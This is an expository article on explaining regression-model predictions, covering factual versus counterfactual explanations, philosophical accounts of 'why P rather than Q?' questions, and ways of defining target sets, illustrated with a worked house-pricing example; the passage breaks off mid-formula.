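# Factual and counterfactual explanations of regression models: answering "why P rather than Q?" when the output is a number

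## Regression predictions and two ways to explain them

A regression model takes a description of a case and returns a number, such as the price of a house, the length of a hospital stay or a credit score. People who depend on that number may want to know why the model gave it, or why it gave that number rather than the one they expected. Explainable AI, the field that studies how to make predictive models' outputs understandable, offers two main kinds of answer. A factual explanation accounts for the prediction by the case's actual features. A counterfactual explanation describes how the case would have had to differ for the model to give another, specified output. Researchers developed most methods of both kinds for classifiers, which assign cases to categories, and have given numerical outputs much less attention.

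### Numbers and classes

James and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, write the relation between the features X of a case and the quantity of interest Y as

Y = f(X) + ε,

where f is an unknown function and ε is an error that nobody could predict from those features. Building a model means estimating f from past cases for which both X and Y are on record. The simplest assumption is that f is linear, so that each feature has a single coefficient, a fixed amount by which the output rises or falls per unit of the feature. Boosted trees and neural networks assume much less about the shape of f. They can be more accurate as a result, but a reader can no longer see from the fitted model how any one feature bears on the output, and this is the main reason for wanting a separate method of explanation.

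A problem is one of regression if Y is a quantity, such as an income or the value of a house, and one of classification if Y is a category, such as whether a borrower defaults or which of three diagnoses fits a patient. James and colleagues add that the distinction is "not always that crisp". Logistic regression, for instance, is a method for problems with two classes, but it works by estimating a probability, which is a number. Many other classifiers do the same, so one can ask about either the class or the number. In a book chapter on counterfactual explanations, Dandl and Molnar discuss a bank customer to whom a model gives a 24.2% probability of being a good credit risk, and they look for changes that would raise the probability above 50%. A customer who asks why the bank refused the loan has a classification question, while one who asks why the figure was 24% has a regression question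 about the same model.

### The house at 340

A small linear model will serve as the running example. It prices houses, in thousands of euros, by the rule

price = 60 + 3 × area (m²) + 20 × bathrooms − 4 × distance to the centre (km).

For a house of 100 m² with one bathroom, 10 km from the centre, the rule gives 60 + 300 + 20 − 40 = 340. The owner expected 400.

The coefficients are fictional, but people do price homes with models this simple. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) fitted linear regressions to the prices of flats sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. A model with only two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, was almost exactly as accurate as one with eight, and the models explained 82% of the variance in price. The owner's disappointment also has a precedent in Dandl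 and Molnar's example of a landlord, Anna, whose model predicts that she can charge 900 euros a month for a flat when she had expected 1,000 or more. A one-line model needs no explaining, but it is useful here because anyone can check a proposed explanation of it by arithmetic, which is seldom possible with the models that people actually want explained.

A factual explanation of the owner's prediction is that the model gave 340 because it started from 60, added 300 for the floor area and 20 for the bathroom, and subtracted 40 for the distance to the centre. A counterfactual explanation is that the model would have given 400 if the floor area had been 120 m² and everything else had stayed the same.

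The factual sentence lists each feature's contribution to the prediction. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes explanations of this type as showing which features mainly contributed to an outcome, such as a bank refusing a loan because the applicant has a low income and high existing debt. The survey also points out that most methods for producing such lists calculate the contributions by comparing the input with another one, called a baseline. The sentence about the house implicitly compares it with a house that has no floor area and no bathroom and stands exactly at the centre, which the model would price at 60. No such house exists, and with a more ordinary baseline the same three features would have different contributions.

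Some authors use "factual explanation" differently. *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2025), a paper on models of event sequences, defines it as the smallest subset of feature values that leads to the observed output. This definition gives quite different results for numbers and for classes. Suppose an estate agent only wants to know whether the model prices a house under 400. For the owner's house, the area and the single bathroom are enough to settle this, because they bring the price to 380 at most and distance can only lower it, so the explanation can leave distance out. But if the output to be explained is exactly 340, the explanation must include all three features, because letting any one of them vary changes the prediction. The smallest sufficient set is then the whole description of the house, which explains very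 little. This kind of explanation is useful for a regression model only after the exact number has been replaced with a range.

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their main example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Because the definition uses scores, it applies to regression unchanged. They write that the changed values should ideally differ as little as possible from the real ones, but they expect several counterfactuals to be true at once and often to be more helpful together than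 the single closest one. The house also has several. Three extra bathrooms would also bring the prediction to 400, and so would the combination of 10 m² more, a second bathroom and a site 2.5 km nearer the centre. A better location alone would not be enough, because the model predicts only 380 for the house even at the very centre.

### What counts as a different output

All these counterfactuals aim at 400 because the owner named 400. With a classifier, the user often doesn't have to name a target, because the alternatives to the current label can be listed. There is one alternative if the classifier has two classes, and there are two if it has three. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package of that name, describes a method called WhatIf that relies on this. WhatIf returns the most similar known case that has any label other than the current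 one. To extend the method to regression, Dandl and colleagues had to ask the user for an interval of desired outputs, which can be any interval of real numbers. In their regression example, which uses a different search method, a model predicts a retinol concentration of about 343 nanograms per millilitre in a patient's blood plasma, and they look for changes that would raise the prediction to 500 or more, a threshold that nothing in the model singles out.

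If nobody supplies a number, a search for the smallest change that alters the output will favour trivial changes. In the house example, one more square metre changes the output from 340 to 343, and moving the house 250 metres towards the centre changes it to 341. Both changes are smaller than an extension of 20 m², so the search would select them over it. Half a square metre would also alter the output, and so would any smaller addition, so the search has no end point. With a classifier, by contrast, the search for the nearest different output leads to the boundary between two classes. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) make the same observation about regression in general in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, where they note that outputs can shift under arbitrarily small changes of input and that the resulting counterfactuals are too close to the original case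 to be informative.

Regression trees are less sensitive than this. They sort cases into groups and predict the same value for every case in a group, so many small changes have no effect. The retinol model is a tree, for example, and changing only the patient's age does not change its prediction. But a tree usually has many groups, so it is still unclear which group's value the questioner has in mind.

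One could require the output to change by some minimum amount, but someone must then choose that amount, and Spooner and colleagues show that the answer can depend heavily on the choice. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of how people use counterfactual explanations, handles regression by setting a threshold that the new prediction should exceed. The owner would probably also put the question as a threshold, 400 or more. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, attributes the difficulty with regression to the lack of any "natural class boundary to cross", and finds that counterfactuals aimed at a target number are often less intuitive. That seems right when an analyst picks a target because the software requires one, but it is less convincing for the owner or Anna, who had a figure in mind before they asked.

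Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, conclude that users should include the comparison figure in their question. A user should ask, for example, why an item is worth 1,200 dollars now when its usual price is 1,000. Their point is about factual explanations, so these need a stated alternative just as counterfactual ones do. Philosophers studied the question "why P rather than Q?" long before anyone asked it about models. P is the fact, here the prediction of 340, and Q is the foil, the alternative that did not occur, here 400. A classifier's list of classes supplies candidates for Q, but a regression model has no such list, so Q has to come from outside the model.

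With Q set at 400, one could classify houses by whether the model prices them above 400 and apply existing methods for explaining classifiers, but Letzgus and colleagues object that this discards the amounts. They consider an item with a predicted price P and a seller who will accept no less than 1,000. The function P²/1000 exceeds 1,000 in exactly the cases where P does, and so does tanh(P − 1000) + 1000, which flattens out very close to 1,000 on either side. The three functions are therefore identical as classifiers. For an item at 1,100, they give an excess over 1,000 of 100, 210 and about 1 respectively, and only the first is money the seller would receive. An explanation that divides the excess among the features will therefore be wrong by a large factor if it uses the wrong function, and the classification alone does not determine which function is right.

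By the same argument, regression has an advantage over classification. The contributions to the house's price are in thousands of euros, like the price, and the owner can add them up. A classifier's internal score has no unit that a layperson would recognise, and neither do the contributions that a method divides it into.

### The model and the market

The counterfactual describes what the model would output for a different input. It doesn't show that the house would sell for 400 if the owner built 20 m² more, because a buyer may value it differently. Wachter and colleagues compare a model to a person with beliefs. Someone might trust an acquaintance because he is a Capricorn, and would not trust him if he weren't one. This explains the belief correctly, but it isn't evidence that star signs are related to honesty. Dandl and Molnar note that the inputs cause the prediction, whether or not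 the things they represent cause the real outcome.

In a model of New York flat prices, each bathroom adds $350,000. The predictions are reasonable for flats with a normal layout, but the model doesn't account for the number of bathrooms per bedroom, and it greatly overpriced a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A factual explanation that credits the second bathroom with $350,000 would describe the model accurately but be a poor guide to what the flat was worth.

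Coefficients can also mislead when the predictions are good. *Instrument variable detection with graph learning* (2020), a study of house prices in Sydney, warns that linear regression may give unreliable estimates of causal effects unless the analyst has checked the causal structure behind the data. If houses with a second bathroom tend to be recently renovated, a model without renovation data may attribute the value of the renovations to the bathroom, and an owner who installs one will not gain the full 20. Recording more features does not always solve this problem. The Sydney study notes that the lasso, a common technique for fitting linear models with few features, may pick one at random from a group of closely correlated features and drop the others. Two analysts with slightly different samples could then get models that predict about equally well but explain the same price by different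 features.

The explanations are still useful, because a person who disputes a valuation, or has to decide whether to rely on it, has good reason to ask about the model itself. Dandl and colleagues mention that an explanation that conflicts with what a user knows about the subject can reveal a biased or inaccurate model. But the owner has so far received only one sentence of each kind, and it is not obvious that either tells him why the model gave 340 rather than 400. That depends on what someone asking that question wants to know, whether his 400 means exactly that figure or anything above it, and how a method can then find an answer when the model is too complicated for arithmetic.

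## What philosophers mean by "why P rather than Q?"

Philosophers began to study questions like the owner's closely around 1980, and one of their first examples was the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. As Gijsbers (2017) tells the story in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Alan Garfinkel, who used the example in 1981, concluded that the object of an explanation is a state of affairs together with a definite set of alternatives to it.

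Bas van Fraassen had called this set the contrast class a year earlier. His example is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate it rather than throwing it away, but it doesn't explain why he chose the apple over the other fruits. Anyone who asks why P happened rather than the alternatives assumes that P happened and that none of the alternatives did.

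For a regression model, the contrast class could be every other number, and one answer seldom accounts for all of them. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) ask why a flagpole is 12 metres high. If the timber merchant's tallest tree was 12 metres, that explains why the pole is no higher, but not why it is no lower. Similarly, the house's distance from the centre, which takes 40 off the price, may help explain why the model didn't predict more than 340, but it can't explain why the model didn't predict less.

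### How a comparison selects a cause

A contrast class identifies the alternatives that matter, but an event has many causes, and the explainer still has to choose among them. Germund Hesslow proposed in the 1980s that the comparison also determines this choice. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, retells Hesslow's example of a burning barn. The barn caught fire because someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay, but also because there was oxygen, the hay was dry and there were no sprinklers. Most people accept the cigarette as the answer because they compare the barn with other barns that didn't burn, which also have oxygen, dry hay and no sprinklers.

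Hesslow states this as two conditions. A cause explains why an object has some property, in comparison with a reference class of other objects, if

- the others would also have had the property if the cause had been present in them, and
- the object itself would have lacked the property without the cause.

Oxygen fails the first condition, since the other barns have oxygen and are still standing.

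Suppose the owner compares his house with others on the same road that have 120 m² and one bathroom, which the model prices at 400. If those houses had only 100 m², the model would price them at 340 too, so floor area meets both conditions. Distance fails, because those houses are just as far out and are still priced at 400. Now suppose he compares his house with flats at the centre that have 100 m² and two bathrooms, which the model also prices at 400. Floor area is now the same, and the bathroom and the location together account for the difference (20 + 40). The fact is 340 and the foil is 400 in both comparisons, but the two explanations cite different features, so the number alone doesn't determine which features the answer should cite.

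### Temple, Lewis and Lipton

Hesslow's account requires other objects for comparison, but the owner has only named a figure. Other philosophers tried to say what any answer to "why P rather than Q?" must contain.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" need not be a special kind of question. It takes for granted that P is true and Q is false, so he read it as "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer statement. This view is tempting for regression because a model that outputs 340 can't also output 400, so explaining the 340 seems to explain the absence of 400 as well. The sum 60 + 300 + 20 − 40 would then be a complete answer.

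But the same answer would be equally complete for a buyer who had expected 300 or any other figure. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, raises this objection against a view similar to Temple's, that one explains the fact and then observes that it ruled out the foil. If a race took place at high altitude, where Johnson does well and Christie doesn't, the altitude explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, finds the reduction defective wherever the possible outcomes exclude one another and one of them has to occur. "P and not Q" is then equivalent to P, so mentioning Q doesn't change the question. The outputs of a regression model are outcomes of this kind.

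Lipton also points out that the fact often doesn't rule out the foil. One can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, even though Smith having it doesn't prevent Jones from having it too. A good answer is that only Smith had untreated syphilis.

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis says that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Adding "rather than Q" to "why P?" asks for information about P's history that would not also have been true of Q's history if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it would have helped cause a visit to Oxford too, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford.

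Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It would still pass Lewis's test, because an invitation from Monash wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford. The test fails in the same way for the two patients. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis would not explain why Smith rather than Jones had paresis, but it would still pass the test, because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and could not have caused Jones's. Comparing kinds of causes instead of particular causes doesn't help. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of his going to Oxford, so the Monash invitation fails the revised test even when it was the only one.

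Lipton's own proposal, the Difference Condition, compares what actually happened in both cases. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to occur. Smith's syphilis meets the condition because Jones didn't have syphilis, and Monash's invitation to Lewis meets it because Oxford didn't invite him. If Oxford had also invited him, the explanation would fail, as it should. Lipton models the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. A cause can meet the condition without making the effect likely. For example, Sober mentions that only a minority of people with tertiary syphilis develop paresis.

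Sober objects that a single cause can account for both halves of a contrast. A coin's heavy bias towards heads can explain why it landed heads rather than tails without reference to a second, unbiased coin. He instead requires the cited causes to bring about P, bring about the absence of Q, and make P more probable than Q. He therefore disagrees with Lewis, who held that we cannot explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, whatever the probabilities, because the other outcome would have had exactly the same history.

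A fitted regression model is normally deterministic, so Lewis's scruple doesn't apply to its predictions. But determinism also makes Sober's condition very easy to meet. A full description of the house, together with the formula, gives 340 a probability of one and every other number zero. The same explanation would therefore answer both why the prediction is 340 rather than 400 and why it is 340 rather than 300. Sober counts this as an advantage of deterministic theories, but it is a drawback for the owner because the answer again doesn't depend on his 400.

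### Several differences at once

Lipton lists several questions that the Difference Condition leaves open, and most of them also arise when explaining predictions. One is which absence counts as the counterpart of a cause. Cambridge's not inviting Lewis is irrelevant to his choice between Monash and Oxford, but we can't tell why from the condition alone. The question is easy to answer for a model, because the counterpart of a feature is the same feature in the other case.

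The absence of a cause is harder to define when the cause is a quantity, because every house has some floor area, whereas Jones simply doesn't have syphilis. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) proposes answers of the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D", which avoid this problem. For example, the model gave 340 rather than 400 because the area is 100 m² rather than 120 m².

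Stating the second contrast also exposes misleading answers. Gijsbers discusses a well-known puzzle about salt that dissolves in water after someone has cast a dissolving spell on it. All salt under such a spell dissolves, but citing the spell suggests a contrast with ordinary salt, which would have dissolved too. Telling the owner that his price is low because his house has one bathroom would mislead him in the same way if the houses he has in mind also have one.

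The condition is also hard to apply when there aren't two actual cases. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even if there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Likewise, an owner who simply expected 400 has no second house to compare with his own.

Lipton's last question is what an explanation requires when there are several differences, as he thinks there nearly always are, and some work against others. Suppose the owner has a colleague whose house has 120 m² and two bathrooms but is 15 km from the centre. The model's price for it is 60 + 360 + 40 − 60 = 400. The larger area adds 60 and the second bathroom adds 20, which together are more than the price gap between the houses, but the longer distance subtracts 20.

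The distance differs between the houses and affects both prices, but it isn't a reason why the owner's price is lower, since without it the gap would widen to 80. If an explanation leaves the distance out, though, the amounts no longer add up. An explanation could also leave out both the distance and the bathroom and attribute exactly 60 to the area, which is arithmetically correct but hides two of the three differences. Lipton doesn't try to settle which differences an explanation should mention. Deciding this means weighing them against one another, which requires amounts. A regression model supplies those amounts, whereas a medical history usually doesn't.

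### What a second case holds fixed

Lipton argues that people who ask about Smith and Jones often really want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that, so they use Jones as a surrogate.

The underlying question is what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. Such questions are often too vague to answer. If Johnson had lost the race, he might have trained less, or any of the other runners might have been faster. In Lipton's account, a specific foil reduces this vagueness. It narrows the supposition, since losing to Christie is only one of many ways to lose. If the foil is an actual second case, it also holds fixed everything the two cases have in common, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about.

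The counterfactuals for the house are vague in the same way, since several quite different changes would each bring the price to 400. Specifying 400 narrows the question by excluding prices such as 343 and 1,000, but it doesn't specify any features of the house. Using a neighbour's house priced at 400 as the contrast specifies both the price and the features. If that house has 120 m² and is otherwise the same, only the area can explain the difference in price, because the bathroom and the location don't differ.

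### Whether every explanation is contrastive

Van Fraassen, James Woodward, Petri Ylikoski and Kareem Khalifa all hold that explanations answer contrastive questions even when nobody states the foil. Their basic argument is that questions like the priest's are ambiguous, because we can't tell what would count as an answer until someone supplies the alternative. Woodward, for instance, describes what is to be explained as a variable taking one of its possible values, which fits a numerical output without adjustment.

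Lipton gave a further argument, which Gijsbers examines at length. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. The contrastive question is therefore easier to answer here than the plain one, which would be impossible if it were the plain question with something added. Gijsbers gives a more drastic example of a man who repeatedly sticks a knife in his hand because putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but it doesn't explain to an onlooker why he uses the knife.

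In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa argues that a foil makes sense only if a person could reasonably have expected it in the circumstances, given some view that the community takes seriously. He likens a demand for explanation to a reproach. Someone who asks a flatmate why the dishes are dirty thinks they should have been clean, and someone who asks why P rather than Q thinks Q was to be expected. Copernicus's opponents asked why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting, because a moving Earth ought to make them appear to shift. By this standard, 400 is a proper foil if the owner has seen similar houses valued at that price, but four million isn't, even though the model didn't output that number either.

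On the other side are Temple, David-Hillel Ruben and several others, who analyse contrastive questions in terms of plain ones. Their strongest argument is that people seem able to ask a plain question without having a contrast in mind. Someone may want to know why there is a green flame here without wondering why it isn't red, or why there is a flame at all. A contrastivist can always rewrite this as "why is there a green flame here rather than not?", but Ruben calls the addition a "tedious pleonasm", since it excludes nothing that the plain question didn't already exclude. This view can also account for Lipton's evening at the theatre. Christopher Hitchcock suggests that to explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* is to explain why he saw *Jumpers*, given that he saw one of the two. His preference is enough to explain that.

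Gijsbers defended contrastivism in 2011, but by 2017 he thought the dispute was verbal. A contrastive explanation is part of the full explanation, which would answer every possible contrast. Both sides can accept this and disagree only about which of the two should be called an explanation. He adds that nobody ever gives the full explanation, because it would have to cover the event's entire causal history. If a colleague falls past the window, it hardly helps to learn that he was falling past a higher floor a second earlier, even though that fact and the laws of motion were sufficient for him to fall past this one.

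Gijsbers's reconciliation is convincing, but its last step doesn't apply to models. Anyone with access to a model can write down the whole calculation from inputs to output, although this doesn't explain why the training data led to those coefficients. The calculation takes one line for the house and may take millions of multiplications for a neural network.

The case for contrastive questions about models is therefore practical, as Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke illustrates. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would give the driver little help, because many of them also cause the car to run, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. The driver needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

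### Four questions about one house

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish four types of explanatory question, which Miller reproduces. The house can illustrate all of them.

| Type | General form | For the house |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why 340? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why 340 rather than 400? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P, while object b has Q? | Why 340 when the neighbour's is 400? |
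| T-contrast | Why does a have P at one time, but Q at another? | Why 340 now when it was 400 last year? |

The answer to the plain question is the whole sum. The P-contrast has one answer for each way the model could produce 400. The O-contrast has only one answer if the neighbour's house differs only in its area, which is 120 m².

The T-contrast needs more information, because the change may be in the data or in the model. The land registry may have corrected the floor area from 120 m² to 100 m². Or the house's record may be unchanged, but the company has refitted its model and the value of a square metre has dropped from 3.6 to 3. In that case last year's price was 60 + 360 + 20 − 40 = 400, and no feature of the house explains the fall.

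Ylikoski separates the second type from the last two. In a P-contrast, the foil is imaginary and incompatible with the fact, while the other two contrast the fact with something that also happened, in a different process. Gijsbers goes further and treats the case of Smith and Jones as two questions in one: why Smith fell ill rather than staying healthy, and why Jones stayed healthy rather than falling ill. The answer applies the same generalisation, that untreated syphilis leads to paresis, to each man. For two houses, the generalisation is the model, which the explainer applies to each house.

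People ask for comparisons of this kind. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such questions.

### Miller's formal version

Miller surveyed more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. The finding he considers most important is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P rather than Q, often without stating Q, and typically when P surprised them and they had expected Q. This supports the idea that someone who questions a price has an alternative in mind, but the survey can't show whether that alternative is a definite figure like 400 or only "more than that".

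Miller uses structural causal models to make the idea precise enough for software. Such a model consists of variables and functions that compute some variables from others, and one can override a variable and recompute the rest. Trained predictors fit this format, with the features as causes of the output. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used structural causal models to define a cause. Roughly, a set of variable values causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred with other values for those variables, and if no smaller set meets this condition.

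Miller's answer to a contrastive question is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is one or more variables, x is their actual value and y is another value. For a fact P and a hypothetical foil Q, the pair must meet five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of a cause of P in the actual situation.
2. Q is false in the actual situation.
3. There is some feasible hypothetical situation in which X = y is at least part of a cause of Q.
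4. The two halves of the pair have no value in common.
5. X is as large as the other conditions allow.

The fourth condition is Lipton's requirement of a difference. If Q actually happened in a second situation, the definition is simpler, because that situation replaces the hypothetical one. Miller calls questions with a hypothetical foil "counterfactual" and questions with an actual surrogate "bi-factual". The preprint, Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), uses "alternative" and "congruent" for the same two types.

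His example is a toy program that identifies arthropods from a table of their features. A bee has six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings, and a fly has six legs, five eyes, no stinger and two wings. Having six legs is a cause of the output "bee", because the program would not output "bee" for any other number of legs. But it doesn't help answer "why a bee rather than a fly?", since the fly also has six legs. The answer consists of the two differences, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Someone who knew only the number of wings couldn't explain why the output was "bee", but could satisfactorily explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly".

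For the house, too many pairs satisfy the third condition. Only one row of the table describes a fly, but the model outputs 400 for endlessly many houses. The pair ⟨100 m², 120 m²⟩ qualifies, and so does ⟨one bathroom, four bathrooms⟩. Even ⟨100 m², 110 m²⟩ qualifies, because a second bathroom and a better location can make up the rest of the difference. The definition was written for a short list of classes, so when the foil is a number, somebody still has to choose among the pairs.

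For some foils, by contrast, no pair exists. The owner might ask why the model didn't give 400 to a house of 100 m² with one bathroom, whatever its location, but the price can't exceed 380. Miller thinks the proper reply in such cases is that the foil is impossible.

When the second house is real, the values of y are given. For the colleague's house, the bi-factual definition returns three pairs, one each for area, bathrooms and distance. It doesn't give the amount each pair contributes or show that distance works in the opposite direction, so Lipton's question about opposing differences remains open. Miller's general definition does cover the refitted model, because the two situations may involve different models. The answer can then cite a difference between their functions, such as 3.6 per square metre last year and 3 now.

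Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from an explanation. A pair that meets the conditions is a contrastive cause, but it becomes an explanation only if it tells the questioner something they were unsure of. For example, telling an owner that the neighbour has 20 m² more and that the model adds 3 per square metre is not an explanation if he already knows both facts.

### Contrastive questions and counterfactual answers

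Miller's phrase "counterfactual question" can be confusing, because most people in explainable AI use "counterfactual" for a type of answer. A question is "contrastive" if it names an alternative to what happened. "Factual" and "counterfactual" describe the form of an answer, and an answer can take either form whether or not the question is contrastive.

If the owner asks why the model gave 340, the answer can be counterfactual even though he named no alternative, for example, that one more square metre would have made it 343. The question why it gave 340 rather than 400 can have a factual answer. Compared with the colleague's house, the owner's smaller area contributes −60, his single bathroom −20 and his shorter distance +20, which add up to the gap of −60. These attributions relative to 400 are contrastive because they account for the gap between the fact and the foil, and factual because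 they assign that gap to the features the house actually has.

A counterfactual can reach the foil without showing clearly how it differs from the fact. Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions make no explicit use of this difference. He concedes that the omission may be trivial for the algorithm, which could easily compute the difference, but he thinks it is crucial for the person reading the result. Hardly anyone would notice it with three features, but if a model uses eighty and the program returns a complete description of a house that the model would price at 400, the owner has to compare it line by line with the description of their own house to find what made the difference.

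## Turning "rather than Q" into a number or a range

To answer the owner's question, a program needs his "rather than 400" in numerical form, and the form depends on the kind of explanation. A factual method divides up the gap between 340 and the foil, so it needs a reference value, a single number from which to measure that gap. A counterfactual search needs a target set, which determines whether it stops only at exactly 400, at anything above 400, or already at 395. The owner gave a reference value when he named a figure, but he didn't say which other outputs would satisfy him, and many people who question a prediction name no figure at all.

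### Where the reference value comes from

The owner expected 400, and the explanation that would help him depends on how he arrived at that figure. Suppose he had seen listings at 4,000 euros per square metre and multiplied by 100. He and the model then price the same house in different ways, and a useful answer is that the model adds only 3,000 euros per square metre. A description of a different house priced at 400 would not tell him this.

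If nobody states an expectation, software often uses the average of the data instead. SHAP, a widely used method for calculating contributions, typically measures them from the model's average output, according to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. If the average is 310, the explanation covers why the valuation is 30 above average, although the owner asked why it is 60 below what he expected. The average also depends on which houses the analyst includes. Adding the villas outside town might raise it to 360, which would put this house below average without any change to the house or the model.

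A comparable case, such as the neighbour's house, provides both a number and the features behind it, and the person asking wants to know why the two cases differ. One can also start with a number or range and look for a case that matches it. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026), which studies how insurers could explain premiums to policyholders, uses the WhatIf method to find the most similar policyholders on record whose predictions fall within a desired range. The result is a combination of features that some real policyholder has, but the person asking didn't choose the comparison and may not find it fair.

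Customers also compare a price with what they paid before. Car insurance premiums in Australia rose by 8% in the 2024–25 financial year, and Fernandes Machado and Huang report that the financial regulator criticised insurers for not telling customers clearly what caused the increases. A driver whose premium rose from 1,000 to 1,080 dollars takes 1,000 as the reference value and asks what changed. A search that varies only the driver's own features might find that avoiding the rush hour would bring the premium back to 1,000. But if the driver also drove at rush hour last year, rush-hour driving doesn't explain the increase.

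When an institution sets a cut-off, the exact number matters in itself. If a bank lends only on houses that the model values at 360 or more, the owner can ask why his house didn't qualify, and a valuation of 359 would be no better for him than 340. The base price in the auction that Letzgus and colleagues describe is also a cut-off, since the seller keeps the item if nobody bids more.

Published demonstrations often use a number that comes from none of these sources. Fernandes Machado and Huang aim for a prediction 10% lower than the current one, a target they describe as "chosen for illustration". For a driver with a predicted claim frequency of 22% a year, they look for changes that bring it below 20%. This is reasonable for showing that a method works, but an insurer might not charge noticeably less at 19.9% than at 20.1%.

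### Five target sets for one house

Spooner and colleagues give a general definition. Let f be the model and q the case in question, so that f(q) = 340 for the house. A target set T is any set of outputs that the model can produce, excluding f(q) itself. The counterfactuals for T are the inputs whose outputs belong to it:

{x : f(x) ∈ T}.

For a classifier, T is usually every class except the current one. The equivalent for the house, every price except the predicted one, would include 340.01, so T has to be smaller. The table below applies five definitions of T to the house and gives the smallest change in floor area that satisfies each, with the other features fixed. The last row assumes that prices in the data have a standard deviation σ of 80 and that the user has set a multiplier λ to 0.5.

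| Target set | Prices that count | Smallest change in area |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 400 | 400 | +20 m² |
| An interval around 400 | 390 to 410 | +16.7 m² |
| At least 400 | 400 or more | +20 m² |
| Any change of at least ε = 60 | 280 or less, 400 or more | +20 m² or −20 m² |
| Outside a band of λσ = 40 | below 300, above 380 | just over 13.3 m² either way |

"Exactly 400" and "at least 400" lead to the same extension here. If a model's output varies continuously, the price can't rise from 340 to above 400 without passing through 400, so the nearest input that reaches at least 400 gives exactly 400. The two targets can lead to different answers when the output moves in steps. If the owner had asked for exactly 390 and could only add bathrooms, no number of them would work, because two more give 380 and three more give 400. If the target were "at least 390", the owner would need to add three.

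For a similar reason, a search for the smallest change usually ends at the near edge of an interval. If an owner says "about 400" and this becomes the interval from 390 to 410, a search that starts from a lower price will return a house priced at 390.

An exact target may also have no solution, as *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes for non-linear models and noisy predictions. A common alternative is to minimise a sum of two terms, the distance from the original input and a penalty for missing the target, with a fixed weight on the penalty. The target is then only a soft constraint. Suppose the owner adds a square metres and the penalty is 0.1 times the squared shortfall:

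a + 0.1 × (60 − 3a)².

The minimum is at a = 19.4 m², which gives a price of 398.3. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the minimum is at a = 14.4 m², which gives a price of 383.3. The user asks for 400 in both cases, but the weight determines how close the price gets to it.

Some methods define the target as a single number but accept a range in practice. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) defines a counterfactual as an input for which the model gives exactly the output specified in advance. However, its algorithm accepts a candidate whose output is within a set tolerance of the target value.

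Fernandes Machado and Huang use a one-sided target, from zero to an upper limit, because people want lower premiums and the predicted quantities can't be negative. The penalty is zero inside this range and otherwise equals the distance to its nearest edge. The owner wants a higher price, so the equivalent target is 400 or above, and the penalty is 60 at a price of 340, 20 at 380, and zero from 400 up. A house at 900 therefore meets the target as well as one at 400, and the second ranks higher only if its inputs are closer to those of the owner's house.

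### A band measured in standard deviations

The last row of the table comes from De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, a software framework that scores models on explainability, robustness and fairness. It treats a prediction as unchanged while it stays in the band

f(q) − λσ to f(q) + λσ,

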